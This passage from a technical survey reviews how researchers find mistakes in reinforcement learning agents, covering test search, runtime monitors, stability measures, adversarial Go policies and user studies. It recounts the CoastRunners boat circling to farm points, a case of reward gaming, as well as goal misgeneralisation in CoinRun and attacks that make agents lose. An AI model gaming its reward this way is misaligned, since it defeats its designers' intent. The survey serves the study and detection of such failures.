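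STARLA, the method of Zolfagharian and colleagues, searches for whole episodes in which the agent breaks a requirement. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates:

1. The agent plays from random starting points to provide the first set of episodes.
2. STARLA groups states in which the agent's action values are nearly the same, rounding each value up to a multiple of a chosen number d.
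3. It scores each episode by its total reward, by its predicted probability of a fault, and by how strongly the agent preferred its chosen action to the second best. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, makes the prediction from the groups of states that appear in the episode.
4. It favours episodes with low rewards, likely faults or weak preferences. It cuts two of them at states from the same group and swaps their endings, or slightly changes one state and lets the agent continue from there.
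5. After up to ten rounds, the testers run the resulting episodes to check that the failures really occur.

In CartPole, the fault was letting the cart leave the track. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the fault was crossing the left edge. Not counting the episodes needed to start the search, STARLA found 2,367 faulty episodes in CartPole, while random testing found 1,789 with the same number of runs. In Mountain Car, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. When the starting episodes also counted towards the budget, STARLA's advantage in Mountain Car was smaller, with 657 faulty episodes against 591.

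These gains are much smaller than those Uesato and colleagues reported, probably because failures were common. The CartPole agent failed in about a third of episodes under random testing, so a better search method had little room to improve on that rate.

The final check is also less strict than it sounds. If the agent departs from a recombined episode, the testers replace the state it observes with the recorded one and see whether it then takes the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that the two states are usually very similar and that real sensors are noisy. But if the crash happens only with this replacement, it may show that the agent is sensitive to noise, not that it errs when it sees the true state.

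An independent comparison suggests that random testing is underrated. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five newer methods that generate or alter starting conditions. One of the five was CureFuzz, which favours unfamiliar scenarios and which He and colleagues use to find crashes. Random testing did better than many of the newer methods on simple tasks, but guided search mattered more in complex ones, such as driving through a simulated city. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but SeqDivFuzz found a greater variety.

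### Warning while the agent is running

Testing can't cover every situation, so failure data can also help warn an operator while the agent is running. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) turns STARLA's fault predictor into a monitor. The monitor is a random forest trained on episodes that ended safely or unsafely. At every step, it uses the groups of states visited so far to estimate the probability that the current episode will end in a violation. It raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval passes 50%.

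The table shows the results for 1,000 test episodes per task. In the highway task, a car has to avoid collisions for 30 steps.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

The monitor works very well in the two simpler tasks. In the highway task, it missed a third of the collisions, and false alarms outnumbered the collisions it predicted. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of about 96% there, but this average is weighted towards safe episodes, which make up the vast majority. Counting how often each group of states occurred improved the predictions late in an episode but increased the false alarms to 67.

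SMARLA is presented as a black-box method, but it needs the agent's action values. Unlike a ranking by value gap, the monitor learns from actual crashes, so it can identify harmless-looking patterns of values that often precede a crash. But it can't distinguish between two states with the same values. If an agent hasn't learned that lorries are dangerous and assigns its actions the same values behind a lorry as on an empty road, the monitor puts both situations in the same group.

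The confidence interval doesn't measure this uncertainty either. Its width is the spread of the trees' predictions divided by the square root of the number of trees, so adding trees narrows it even if the training data stay the same. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the true probability only a 2.5% chance of exceeding the interval's upper end, which doesn't follow.

Kang and colleagues also trained monitors on crashes that their test methods had found. The monitors typically reached more than 95% accuracy, even on crashes found by a different method. *ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents controlled by language models and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls too low. In driving tests, it warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms.

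### From a failure to a wrong decision

All these methods need a requirement that a computer can check, which is easy for "never collide" but harder for "drive considerately". They also need a model, a simulator or many labelled episodes. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that STARLA and INDAGO depend on test cases whose results are already known.

Even a confirmed crash may not be the agent's fault, because the starting condition may make success impossible. Kang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if a second, independently trained agent succeeds from the same start. This rule is cautious because it also discards crashes that only a better driver than the second agent could have avoided.

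Identifying the decision that caused the crash is harder. Zolfagharian and colleagues train decision trees to find rules that describe faulty episodes, and for CartPole these rules have a median precision and recall of almost 99%. One rule applies when the cart is near the right edge and the pole leans steeply to the right. The agent then has to push the cart over the edge to keep the pole up. The rule predicts the failure well because the agent has no good option left, but it doesn't identify the mistake, which must have come earlier. SMARLA's alarms have the same limitation, and finding the decision at fault requires a causal analysis of the individual crash.

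Supporters of this approach can reply that it is the only one that measures error directly, while the others infer it from the agent's values, the effect of random actions or inconsistent choices. This is a strong argument against the first and third views. In state C of the earlier four-state table, the agent always chooses wrongly, so a test that starts there and checks for a crash would detect the error, but a measure of inconsistency would miss it.

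The argument is weaker against the second view, because replaying an episode with a different action also measures a real result. An improvement is evidence about a particular decision, whereas a crash is direct evidence only that the episode as a whole went wrong. Tappler and colleagues narrow the search to the steps after a position from which the agent could still have escaped. Rieder and colleagues can assign a risk to each action, but only where they have an accurate model.

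## Does an unstable decision signal a mistake?

If unstable decisions were usually mistakes, an agent's errors would be easy to find. A researcher could change a state slightly and check whether the agent's action changed, without needing value estimates, simulated replays or safety requirements. The four views differ on this more than on anything else. Liu and colleagues built BET on a similar assumption. BET doesn't measure consistency directly, but a newer method does.

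### How STACHE measures stability

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) measures how stable a single decision is. The method needs query access to an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. It also needs states made up of separate factors, which in Taxi are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus one for each non-numerical factor that differs. For example, moving the taxi two rows and changing the destination gives a distance of 3. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1.

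The algorithm is a breadth-first search, which examines nearby states before more distant ones:

1. Put the state in question in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the agent for its action there.
3. If the action is the same as in the original state, add this state to the "robustness region" and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't search beyond it.
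5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

The robustness region is the connected set of states around the original state in which the agent takes the same action. The closest counterfactuals are the smallest changes that alter the decision. For large state spaces, a shorter version of the search stops once it has found all the closest counterfactuals.

STACHE finds the decision boundaries of the agent itself, whereas BET and decision trees give those of a copy of the agent. But STACHE searches by moving from one state description to another, without playing the game, so a region can include situations that never occur. The region's size also depends on which factors the user chooses.

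### Large and small regions in Taxi

Elashkin and Grumberg applied STACHE to a deep Q-network in two situations, before, halfway through and after training. In the first, the taxi is in the top left corner with the passenger, so it should pick the passenger up. In the second, it has to drive to a passenger in the bottom left corner.

| Situation | Training | Action | Correct? | States in region |
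|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger at the taxi | None | North, into a wall | No | 9 |
| Passenger at the taxi | Half | Pick up | Yes | 3 |
| Passenger at the taxi | Full | Pick up | Yes | 3 |
| Passenger elsewhere | Half | North | No | 1 |
| Passenger elsewhere | Full | South | Yes | 125 |

No threshold on region size separates the right decisions from the wrong ones. Flagging every region with fewer than ten states catches both mistakes but also flags both correct pickups. Flagging only regions with fewer than three states misses the taxi that drives into a wall.

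The pickup region is small because of the task. A pickup is correct only if the taxi and the passenger are in the same place, so only the destination can vary. One of the four destinations is where the passenger already is, which leaves three ordinary situations in which this pickup is right. A perfect agent would have a region of about the same size. The map's layout also helps explain the 125 states. A wall blocks the way east from the top left, so a taxi there has to go south first to reach most places.

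Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions for actions that require precision and enlarges the regions for navigation moves. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because the drop from 9 to 3 compares a move north with a pickup, and the pickup region was no smaller after full training than halfway through. The increase from 1 to 125 compares two navigation moves, but in only one situation. Even for navigation, a large region does not guarantee good decisions, since an agent that drove north in every state would have a region of all 500 states but never complete a ride.

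### When a change of action proves a mistake

Elashkin and Grumberg also tested an agent that has to reach a goal in a small, empty MiniGrid room. In one state where the agent moves forward, the region has 16 states, because the agent would still move forward if it stood further to one side. In another state where it moves forward, the region has only two states, because turning the agent or shifting it by a single cell almost always changes its action. Elashkin and Grumberg call this decision brittle and point out that the agent's reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

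The brittle decision seems correct. The goal is further down and to the right, so moving forward brings the agent closer whether it faces down or right. The mistake is in the neighbouring state, one cell higher, where the agent turns right instead of moving forward, although the goal is still below it and to the right. The turn adds at least one extra step.

If two neighbouring states have the same single best action, an agent that acts differently in them must be wrong in at least one. This doesn't apply to the pickup in Taxi, because the best action changes when the passenger is somewhere else. It also doesn't apply where two routes are equally short, as in parts of Cliff Walking.

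In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr use the same logic to test programs whose decisions people can't grade, comparing inputs whose correct answers must agree. In a chess position without pawns or castling, for instance, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and had Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, rate each one in several orientations on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of three to more than six, depending on the check.

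If the ratings differ greatly, at least one of them is badly wrong, but the difference doesn't show which one. Leela may still choose a good move, because wrong ratings can still put the actions in the right order. In one position from a master-level game, however, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after its own recommended move. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate.

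These checks raise few false alarms because, under the rules of chess, the answers should agree. But a program can still pass them if it misjudges every version of a position in the same way.

### Mistakes that an agent makes every time

Go programs have a weakness of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, and when planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

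The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which worked only when KataGo did little or no search. Wang and colleagues protected KataGo against this trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Against an unprotected KataGo with 10 million steps per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

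For most of these games, KataGo predicted with more than 99% confidence that it would win, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. In a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player reports that all current neural Go programs misjudge the same final positions.

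This looks like a repeatable error, but the evidence for stable decisions is indirect. Being confident of winning is different from choosing the same move in similar positions, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much a position had to change before KataGo moved differently. In some games, KataGo's predicted chance of winning also swung wildly before the loss became certain.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind, and the original adversary soon won very few games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries. One beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even though KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The researchers also trained a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the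 last adversary still won 42% of games at the same search level. A program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, lost 78% of games.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that combines the two designs. The network substantially reduced the average success rate of an existing ring attack from 70.44%. But Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against a known attack and much harder to withstand a newly trained one.

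### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained an agent to make a consistent error. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way reached the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline. Even that difference may only mean that the agent was better at avoiding obstacles.

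The agent's value estimates didn't reveal the error either. In 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that the estimates were much higher at the end of the level and that the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right and the value network had learned to detect the wall, but neither had learned to respond to the coin.

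In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents can behave in quite an orderly way in an unfamiliar environment. Their mistakes may therefore be harder to spot than if they behaved erratically. The researchers trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them with a second target later in training, and then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. They used part of the results to score how strongly each agent preferred each object. For pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.73% of the time.

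Choosing between two unfamiliar objects isn't necessarily a mistake, because the training reward may not favour either one. Still, the result weakens the assumption that agents become inconsistent in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, so an agent can consistently pursue a wrong goal it learned earlier in training.

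More varied training reduces the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In grid worlds, this made agents more robust than training on random levels, but it didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

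### Wrong by reward or wrong by intention

KataGo loses the game and the CoinRun agent misses its 10 points, so both make mistakes by the standard of their own reward. The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) did not make a mistake by that standard. It played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress in the race. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

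The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. DeepMind (2020) describes going in circles as the optimal policy under this reward. If so, the agent made no mistakes as measured by action value, although nearly every turn it took went against what its designers intended.

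Langosco and colleagues use the training reward to distinguish the two problems. An agent with a badly specified reward scores well while doing something unintended, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can occur together if an agent learns the wrong goal from a flawed reward.

Even a complete table of true action values would show nothing wrong with the boat's behaviour. Checking whether the boat finishes the race would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to realise that the score doesn't measure this.

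### Can unfamiliarity reveal consistent mistakes?

Defenders of the consistency view can reply that BET also treats states far from its Bones as risky. A coin in the middle of a level never appeared in training, and rings of stones are presumably rare when KataGo plays against itself. Measuring distance from familiar states might therefore reveal some mistakes the agent makes every time.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea in CoinRun. An agent that had trained with the coin at the end of each level was placed in levels with randomly placed coins, where it could ask for help. When it asked, a second agent trained on such levels chose the action. The study ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

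Five methods had the agent ask for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. All five did better than never asking, but the agent made most requests at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it reached the coin. The uncertainty was a sign of an earlier mistake, but it didn't show where the agent had made it.

Two other methods used anomaly detection, which scores how unusual an observation is compared with those from training. One scored the raw image and the other the agent's internal representation of it. Both did better than the uncertainty methods, and the one using the internal representation did best. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as anomaly detection and significantly better than uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect random requests helped because they often came early, before the agent had made a mistake.

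To see why the methods failed, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. A controller given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A controller given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. The agent's representation apparently didn't capture the coin, even when it was visible in the image.

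This is discouraging for methods that measure familiarity inside the agent's network, but less so for BET, which works with the states themselves. If the coin's position were one of the recorded features, a state with the coin in the middle of the level could be far from every Bone, depending on how much weight that feature had. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the raw-image detector did little better than the uncertainty methods partly because the coin covers only a few pixels of the image.

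Familiarity also changes with the data. KataGo still lost to new variants of the ring attack after training on many examples of it, so the error persisted after such positions became familiar. In the boat race, the agent spends its time in the lagoon, so BET would probably treat the lagoon as safe.

### What would decide the matter

Measuring the correlation between how unstable a decision is and how much value it loses, separately for each type of action, would settle whether instability signals a mistake. Taxi is small enough to calculate the true values and the region around every state. Elashkin and Grumberg report regions for only a few states and don't compare them with the value lost.

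Mixing different types of action could hide or even reverse the relationship between instability and mistakes. Suppose one pickup has a region of 1 state and loses 1 point, while another has a region of 3 states and loses none. One navigation move has a region of 20 states and loses 3 points, while another has a region of 100 states and loses 2. Within each type, the less stable decision is worse. But the pickups lose 0.5 points on average and the navigation moves, which have larger regions, lose 2.5, so stable decisions look worse when the two types are combined.

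The comparison should use the value lost, not a count of changed actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly measures an action's regret, the value lost compared with the best action, separately from the agent's uncertainty about what state it is in. The comparison should also hold the size of the value gap roughly constant. *CARL* found that agents spread their choices more widely in critical states, so instability may partly reflect high stakes.

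Even a strong correlation would not show how much of the total loss comes from stable decisions. An agent could make a hundred unstable choices that lose 0.1 points each and one stable mistake that loses 50. Looking for instability would then find most of the mistakes but only a sixth of the loss. The comparison should also report what share of the loss falls in large regions, weighted by how often the agent visits them. The weighting matters even in Taxi, where driving into a wall loses only 1 point if the taxi plays perfectly afterwards, but an agent with a fixed rule stays in place and repeats the move until the episode ends.

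## How these explanations are tested, and what the tests show

The most direct test of these methods would measure how much value the agent loses in the states they flag. Researchers seldom do this and usually check something easier, such as whether a copy of the agent plays as well as the original, or whether random actions at the flagged steps change the result. They tend to call whatever they measure "fidelity", although the measurements are of different things.

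### Copies that play like the agent

Liu and colleagues tested BET mainly by having it play games. They trained an agent for each game, built copies from its records, and averaged each copy's results over 200 episodes. The table shows rewards for the first three games and win rates for two StarCraft II battles. The last column gives the best result among seven other copying methods, including VIPER, BOCMER and ordinary decision trees.

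| Game | Agent | BET | Best other copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | −70.23 | −70.30 | −68.56 |
| Flappy Bird | 24.79 | 24.46 | 24.77 |
| Lunar Lander | 283.33 | 282.63 | 269.22 |
| StarCraft II, 3m | 94.2% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
| StarCraft II, 2s_vs_1sc | 95.3% | 94.0% | 83.9% |

BET's lead was clearest in the harder games. In Lunar Lander, VIPER scored −71.47 and a standard decision tree scored −309.73. Liu and colleagues also compared individual decisions in 100 tests of 1,000 decisions each. BET matched the agent's action more often than the other methods did in every game.

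A model's reward doesn't always reflect how closely it agrees with the agent it copies. In Predator-Prey, BOCMER scored higher than the agent, which was either luck or a sign that it sometimes acted differently. In 3m, BET's win rate was six percentage points lower than the agent's, so it probably acted differently in states that affected the outcome. Those may be the states in which a user most needs a reliable account of the agent.

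BET has to copy the agent well, because otherwise its risk estimates would describe a different policy. But good copying isn't evidence that the flagged states contain mistakes. A perfect copy repeats every mistake the agent makes, and it would pass both tests even if it flagged the wrong states. For instance, with one Bone per action, BET follows the nearest Bone whatever the kernel width σ is, so changing σ affects neither the reward nor the agreement. But changing σ can reverse the ranking of states by risk, as it did for states 0 and −10 in the earlier example.

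Liu and colleagues' only direct check of the risk estimates is a picture of the two-dimensional Moons data set, in which the error-prone areas lie near the boundaries between the classes. But BET defines risk as distance from the Bones, and the boundaries run between the clusters, so the picture mostly confirms that the program calculates risk as defined.

The picture also involves no agent. The class labels serve as both the decisions to copy and the correct answers, so only the copy can be wrong. Even for testing the copy, counting its errors would have been more informative. For example, if it misclassified 12 of 60 new points in the red areas and 3 of 240 elsewhere, the error rates would be 20% and 1.25%, which would support the claim that the red areas mark where the copy is more likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the error-prone states in depth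 and leave this to future work.

### Random actions at the important steps

EDGE and StateMask rank the steps of an episode by importance, so a tester can disturb the top-ranked steps and see whether the result changes. Guo and colleagues designed such a test for EDGE, and Cheng and colleagues adopted it for StateMask:

1. Take the K most important steps of a recorded episode and find the longest unbroken run among them.
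2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of this run.
3. Take random actions until the run ends.
4. Let the agent finish the episode, and record how much the final reward changed in either direction.

Guo and colleagues then calculate

score = log(length share) − log(reward-change share).

The length share is the length of the run divided by the length of the episode. The reward-change share is the absolute change in reward divided by the largest change possible in the game. If the run covers 10 of 200 steps and the reward changes by half the maximum, the shares are 0.05 and 0.5, and the score is log 0.05 − log 0.5 = log 0.1, or about −2.3. A lower score is better because it means a short disturbance had a large effect.

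Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign "for ease of presentation", so the same result scores +2.3 in their work and a higher score is better. Neither number can be compared with BET's fidelity, the share of decisions on which the copy and the agent agree.

The score measures efficiency, not total effect. Disturbing one step out of 200 and changing the reward by 5% of the maximum also gives log 0.1, but a user looking for the decisions that settled a game would hardly consider the two findings equal. In games that end in a win or a loss, many replays leave the result unchanged, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The tester therefore has to average the changes first or add a small constant, and either choice affects the score.

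Testing only one unbroken run of steps is a bigger weakness. If the top 20 steps consist of 15 isolated steps and a run of five, the test randomises only those five, even if they are the lowest-ranked of the 20. Guo and colleagues suggest using several runs in future.

On this test, EDGE did better than four other methods in Pong and in two games with simulated humanoids. StateMask then did better than EDGE in all ten of Cheng and colleagues' games, with K set to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps. This isn't surprising, because StateMask is trained to find steps where random actions leave the return unchanged, and the test measures how much random actions change the return. The result is good evidence that the training worked and that the top-ranked steps are critical, but not that those steps contain mistakes, because neither the training nor the test distinguishes rises in the return from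 falls. Reporting rises and falls separately would be an easy improvement, because the replays already show the sign of each change.

The comparison with the first view is also less fair than it looks. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS and the critical states of Huang and colleagues for their Value-max baseline, but Value-max ranks a step by V(s), the value of the state, whereas both cited methods use differences between action values. An agent that is about to win has a high V(s) even if its remaining choices no longer matter. Cheng and colleagues also test the lazy gap, which does use action values, but in at least four games they had to approximate those values because the agents didn't provide them. Guo and colleagues likewise found that V(s) ranked steps poorly, and they left action values to future work. These results are therefore weak evidence of how HIGHLIGHTS itself would perform.

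Cheng and colleagues also tested the unimportant steps by measuring how far the masked agent's return deviated from the original agent's. The deviation averaged 5.17% over the ten games but varied widely between them. It was zero in CartPole, 0.4% in StarCraft II, 11% in the board game Breakthrough and 15% in DouDizhu.

A small deviation is impressive only if the mask replaces many actions, because a mask that replaces none has a deviation of zero. The CartPole mask was trained without a bonus for masking, so its perfect result means little by itself. Cheng and colleagues plot the share of masked steps for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. Reporting this share for every game would make the deviations much easier to interpret.

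### Making the agent lose

Both groups also used their rankings to attack agents by deliberately making them fail. Cheng and colleagues forced each agent to act randomly at the 10% of steps that a method ranked highest. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell over 500 episodes. In Kick-And-Defend, the agent takes penalty kicks against a goalkeeper.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Lazy gap | Value-max |
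|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.90 | 63.04 | 36.17 | 0.40 |
| Breakthrough | 88.73 | 6.53 | 18.90 | 18.00 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.93 | 2.64 | 28.87 | 14.80 |
| Connect 4 | 35.37 | 33.33 | 22.57 | 26.30 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 28.37 | 10.46 | 28.33 | 24.57 |
| StarCraft II | 83.00 | 70.00 | 72.00 | 77.33 |

StateMask's attack cut the Pong agent's win rate from about 91% of rounds to about 6%. StateMask also had a very large lead in Breakthrough. Its lead in Connect 4 and StarCraft II was small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and in Kick-And-Defend it did no better than the lazy gap.

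The differences shrink when the attacker can disturb more steps. When it can disturb 30% of them, the StarCraft agent loses 97 points under all four rankings, presumably because it loses every game it would otherwise have won. Neither group reports results for an attacker that picks steps at random, which would be the natural control. If the agent also lost 97 points that way, the rankings would contribute nothing at that level.

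Guo and colleagues had earlier run a different version of the attack. They identified the time steps, such as step 40, that mattered most across 2,000 winning episodes, then randomised the agent's actions at the top 30 in new games. This tests whether the ranking carries over to episodes the method has never seen. Randomising the steps EDGE picked reduced the Pong agent's win rate by 65.5 points, more than twice the drop from the next best method. In the two humanoid games, EDGE beat an attention network by only one or two points. The reported p-values were 0.35 and 0.28, so those differences could easily be chance.

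The same attention network shows that predicting results accurately doesn't guarantee a good explanation. It predicted the outcome of unseen Pong episodes with 99.9% accuracy, as EDGE did, but the agent lost only 25.3 points under an attack based on the network's ranking. Guo and colleagues also measured stability, or how little an explanation changes when noise is added to the episode. EDGE was perfectly stable, but only because its basic version gives every episode the same weights.

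A simple method related to the first view came close to EDGE. It ranks steps by the difference in probability between the agent's most likely and least likely actions. When 30 steps chosen this way were randomised in Pong, the agent lost 62.3 points, compared with 65.5 for EDGE. The difference was statistically significant only with ten steps, where the losses were 50.3 and 61.9. This suggests that a score based on the agent's preferences can identify critical steps quite well, at least in Pong, and supports the suspicion that Value-max represents the first view poorly.

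Small differences between methods also deserve caution because the results depend heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the runner lost 35.1 points in Guo and colleagues' attack based on EDGE's ranking, but 2.6 points in Cheng and colleagues' attack based on EDGE's ranking. The two attacks choose their steps differently, which may explain part of the gap.

A successful attack finds moments when the agent is doing well and has a lot to lose. These are mostly the wrong decisions to examine for mistakes. Knowing them helps protect the agent from interference, but it helps find errors only if the agent also tends to err at those moments without interference, which the attack doesn't measure.

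### What people prefer and what they can find

Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend, with important steps highlighted by StateMask, EDGE, Value-max or the lazy gap. About 80% of the participants already knew something about explainable reinforcement learning. They chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. They clearly preferred StateMask, which 71% chose for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. But the study did not ask them to find mistakes, and an explanation that revealed an unexpected mistake might well match their intuition less.

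Guo and colleagues' study of 30 people shows that preference and performance can differ. When participants saw EDGE's explanations next to saliency maps, 21 of the 30 found EDGE more helpful for understanding why an agent had won or lost. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008, but that is the chance of more than 21 such answers. Including 21 raises the p-value to about 0.021, which is still fairly good evidence of a preference.

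The participants also had to tell a well-trained agent from one that had adapted too closely to a single opponent. Of the 15 who had EDGE's explanations, 11 succeeded, compared with 10 of the 15 who had saliency maps. When Guo and colleagues counted only the people who both succeeded and found the explanation helpful, the numbers fell to seven and five, and the difference was again not significant. There was no group without explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind helped.

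People's intuitions about agents can be badly wrong even when an explanation seems to support them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible claims by changing the games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when they shifted and mirrored the bricks, the highlight changed markedly, even when they also moved the ball and paddle.

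In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more strongly, so Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. They found no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their saliency. The displayed score was also highlighted. They altered it in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts but hardly affected the score's saliency.

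The maps may still have shown accurately which pixels affected the network. The Breakout agent may have learned something about one part of the screen, which human observers interpreted as a strategy of aiming at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps as a source of hypotheses rather than as explanations. A flagged state can likewise be treated as a hypothesis that the agent often errs there, and a simulator can be used to check whether another action would do better.

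Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, gave people a task with a right answer. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens, and hid the ship's position from one agent. The two agents scored almost the same on average, and viewers could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play.

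Each explanation showed a frame from the game next to a similar image in which the agent would act differently. One group of 30 people saw an image that a neural network had generated by changing the frame as little as possible. A second group of 30 saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had taken another action. No participant was a machine learning expert. They first watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was faulty, then studied ten explanations per agent and guessed again.

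The number of correct answers rose from 17 to 27 of 30 in the group that saw the generated images. Nobody in this group had identified the specific fault from the videos, but 60% did after seeing the explanations. In the group that saw the real frames, correct answers fell from 19 to 14, which was not statistically significant. The real frames often differed from the original moment in many ways at once, which made it hard to see what had changed the agent's action. Both groups had the same opportunity to think again, so the contrast between them is strong evidence that the generated images helped.

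Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to a test with a known fault, but it doesn't test the choice of moments, because both groups saw the same ones. Olson and colleagues had picked them with a rule based on the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Participants also had to identify a faulty agent, not the decisions it got wrong. The faulty agent scored about as well as the normal one, so its blindness may have caused few mistakes that lowered its score.

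### Testing against known mistakes

Testing whether these methods find mistakes requires a list of decisions known to be wrong. Precision (the share of flagged decisions that are mistakes) and recall (the share of mistakes that the method flags) would then summarise the result.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are mistakes that lose 200 points in total. The table compares three invented methods that each flag 100 decisions.

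| Method | Mistakes found | Precision | Recall | Share of lost points found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Inconsistency | 30 | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Value gap | 10 | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The inconsistency method finds three times as many mistakes as the value gap, but most of those mistakes cause only small losses. The value gap is the better choice for preventing the worst losses, even though 90% of its warnings are false alarms. Its precision of 10% is twice that of random choice, the baseline shown in the random row.

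In small games such as Taxi, a researcher can calculate the list of mistakes exactly. The researcher could stop training at several points, calculate how much value each resulting agent loses in every state, and weight each loss by how often the agent visits that state. These answers would be hidden from the methods under test. BET would receive the agent's records, StateMask would receive a simulator, and the value-gap methods would receive the network's estimates.

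Connect Four would be a harder test, and the parts for it already exist. Kong and colleagues graded an agent's moves with an exact solver, and Cheng and colleagues trained a similar agent for StateMask. In one game that a half-trained agent lost, StateMask ranked the second-to-last move highest, and Cheng and colleagues argue that a different column would have kept a chance of winning. The solver could check this claim and show whether the agent had made a losing move earlier. Cheng and colleagues tested weaker agents in four games, but they scored the explanations with the same randomisation test as before and discussed the mistakes only through selected examples.

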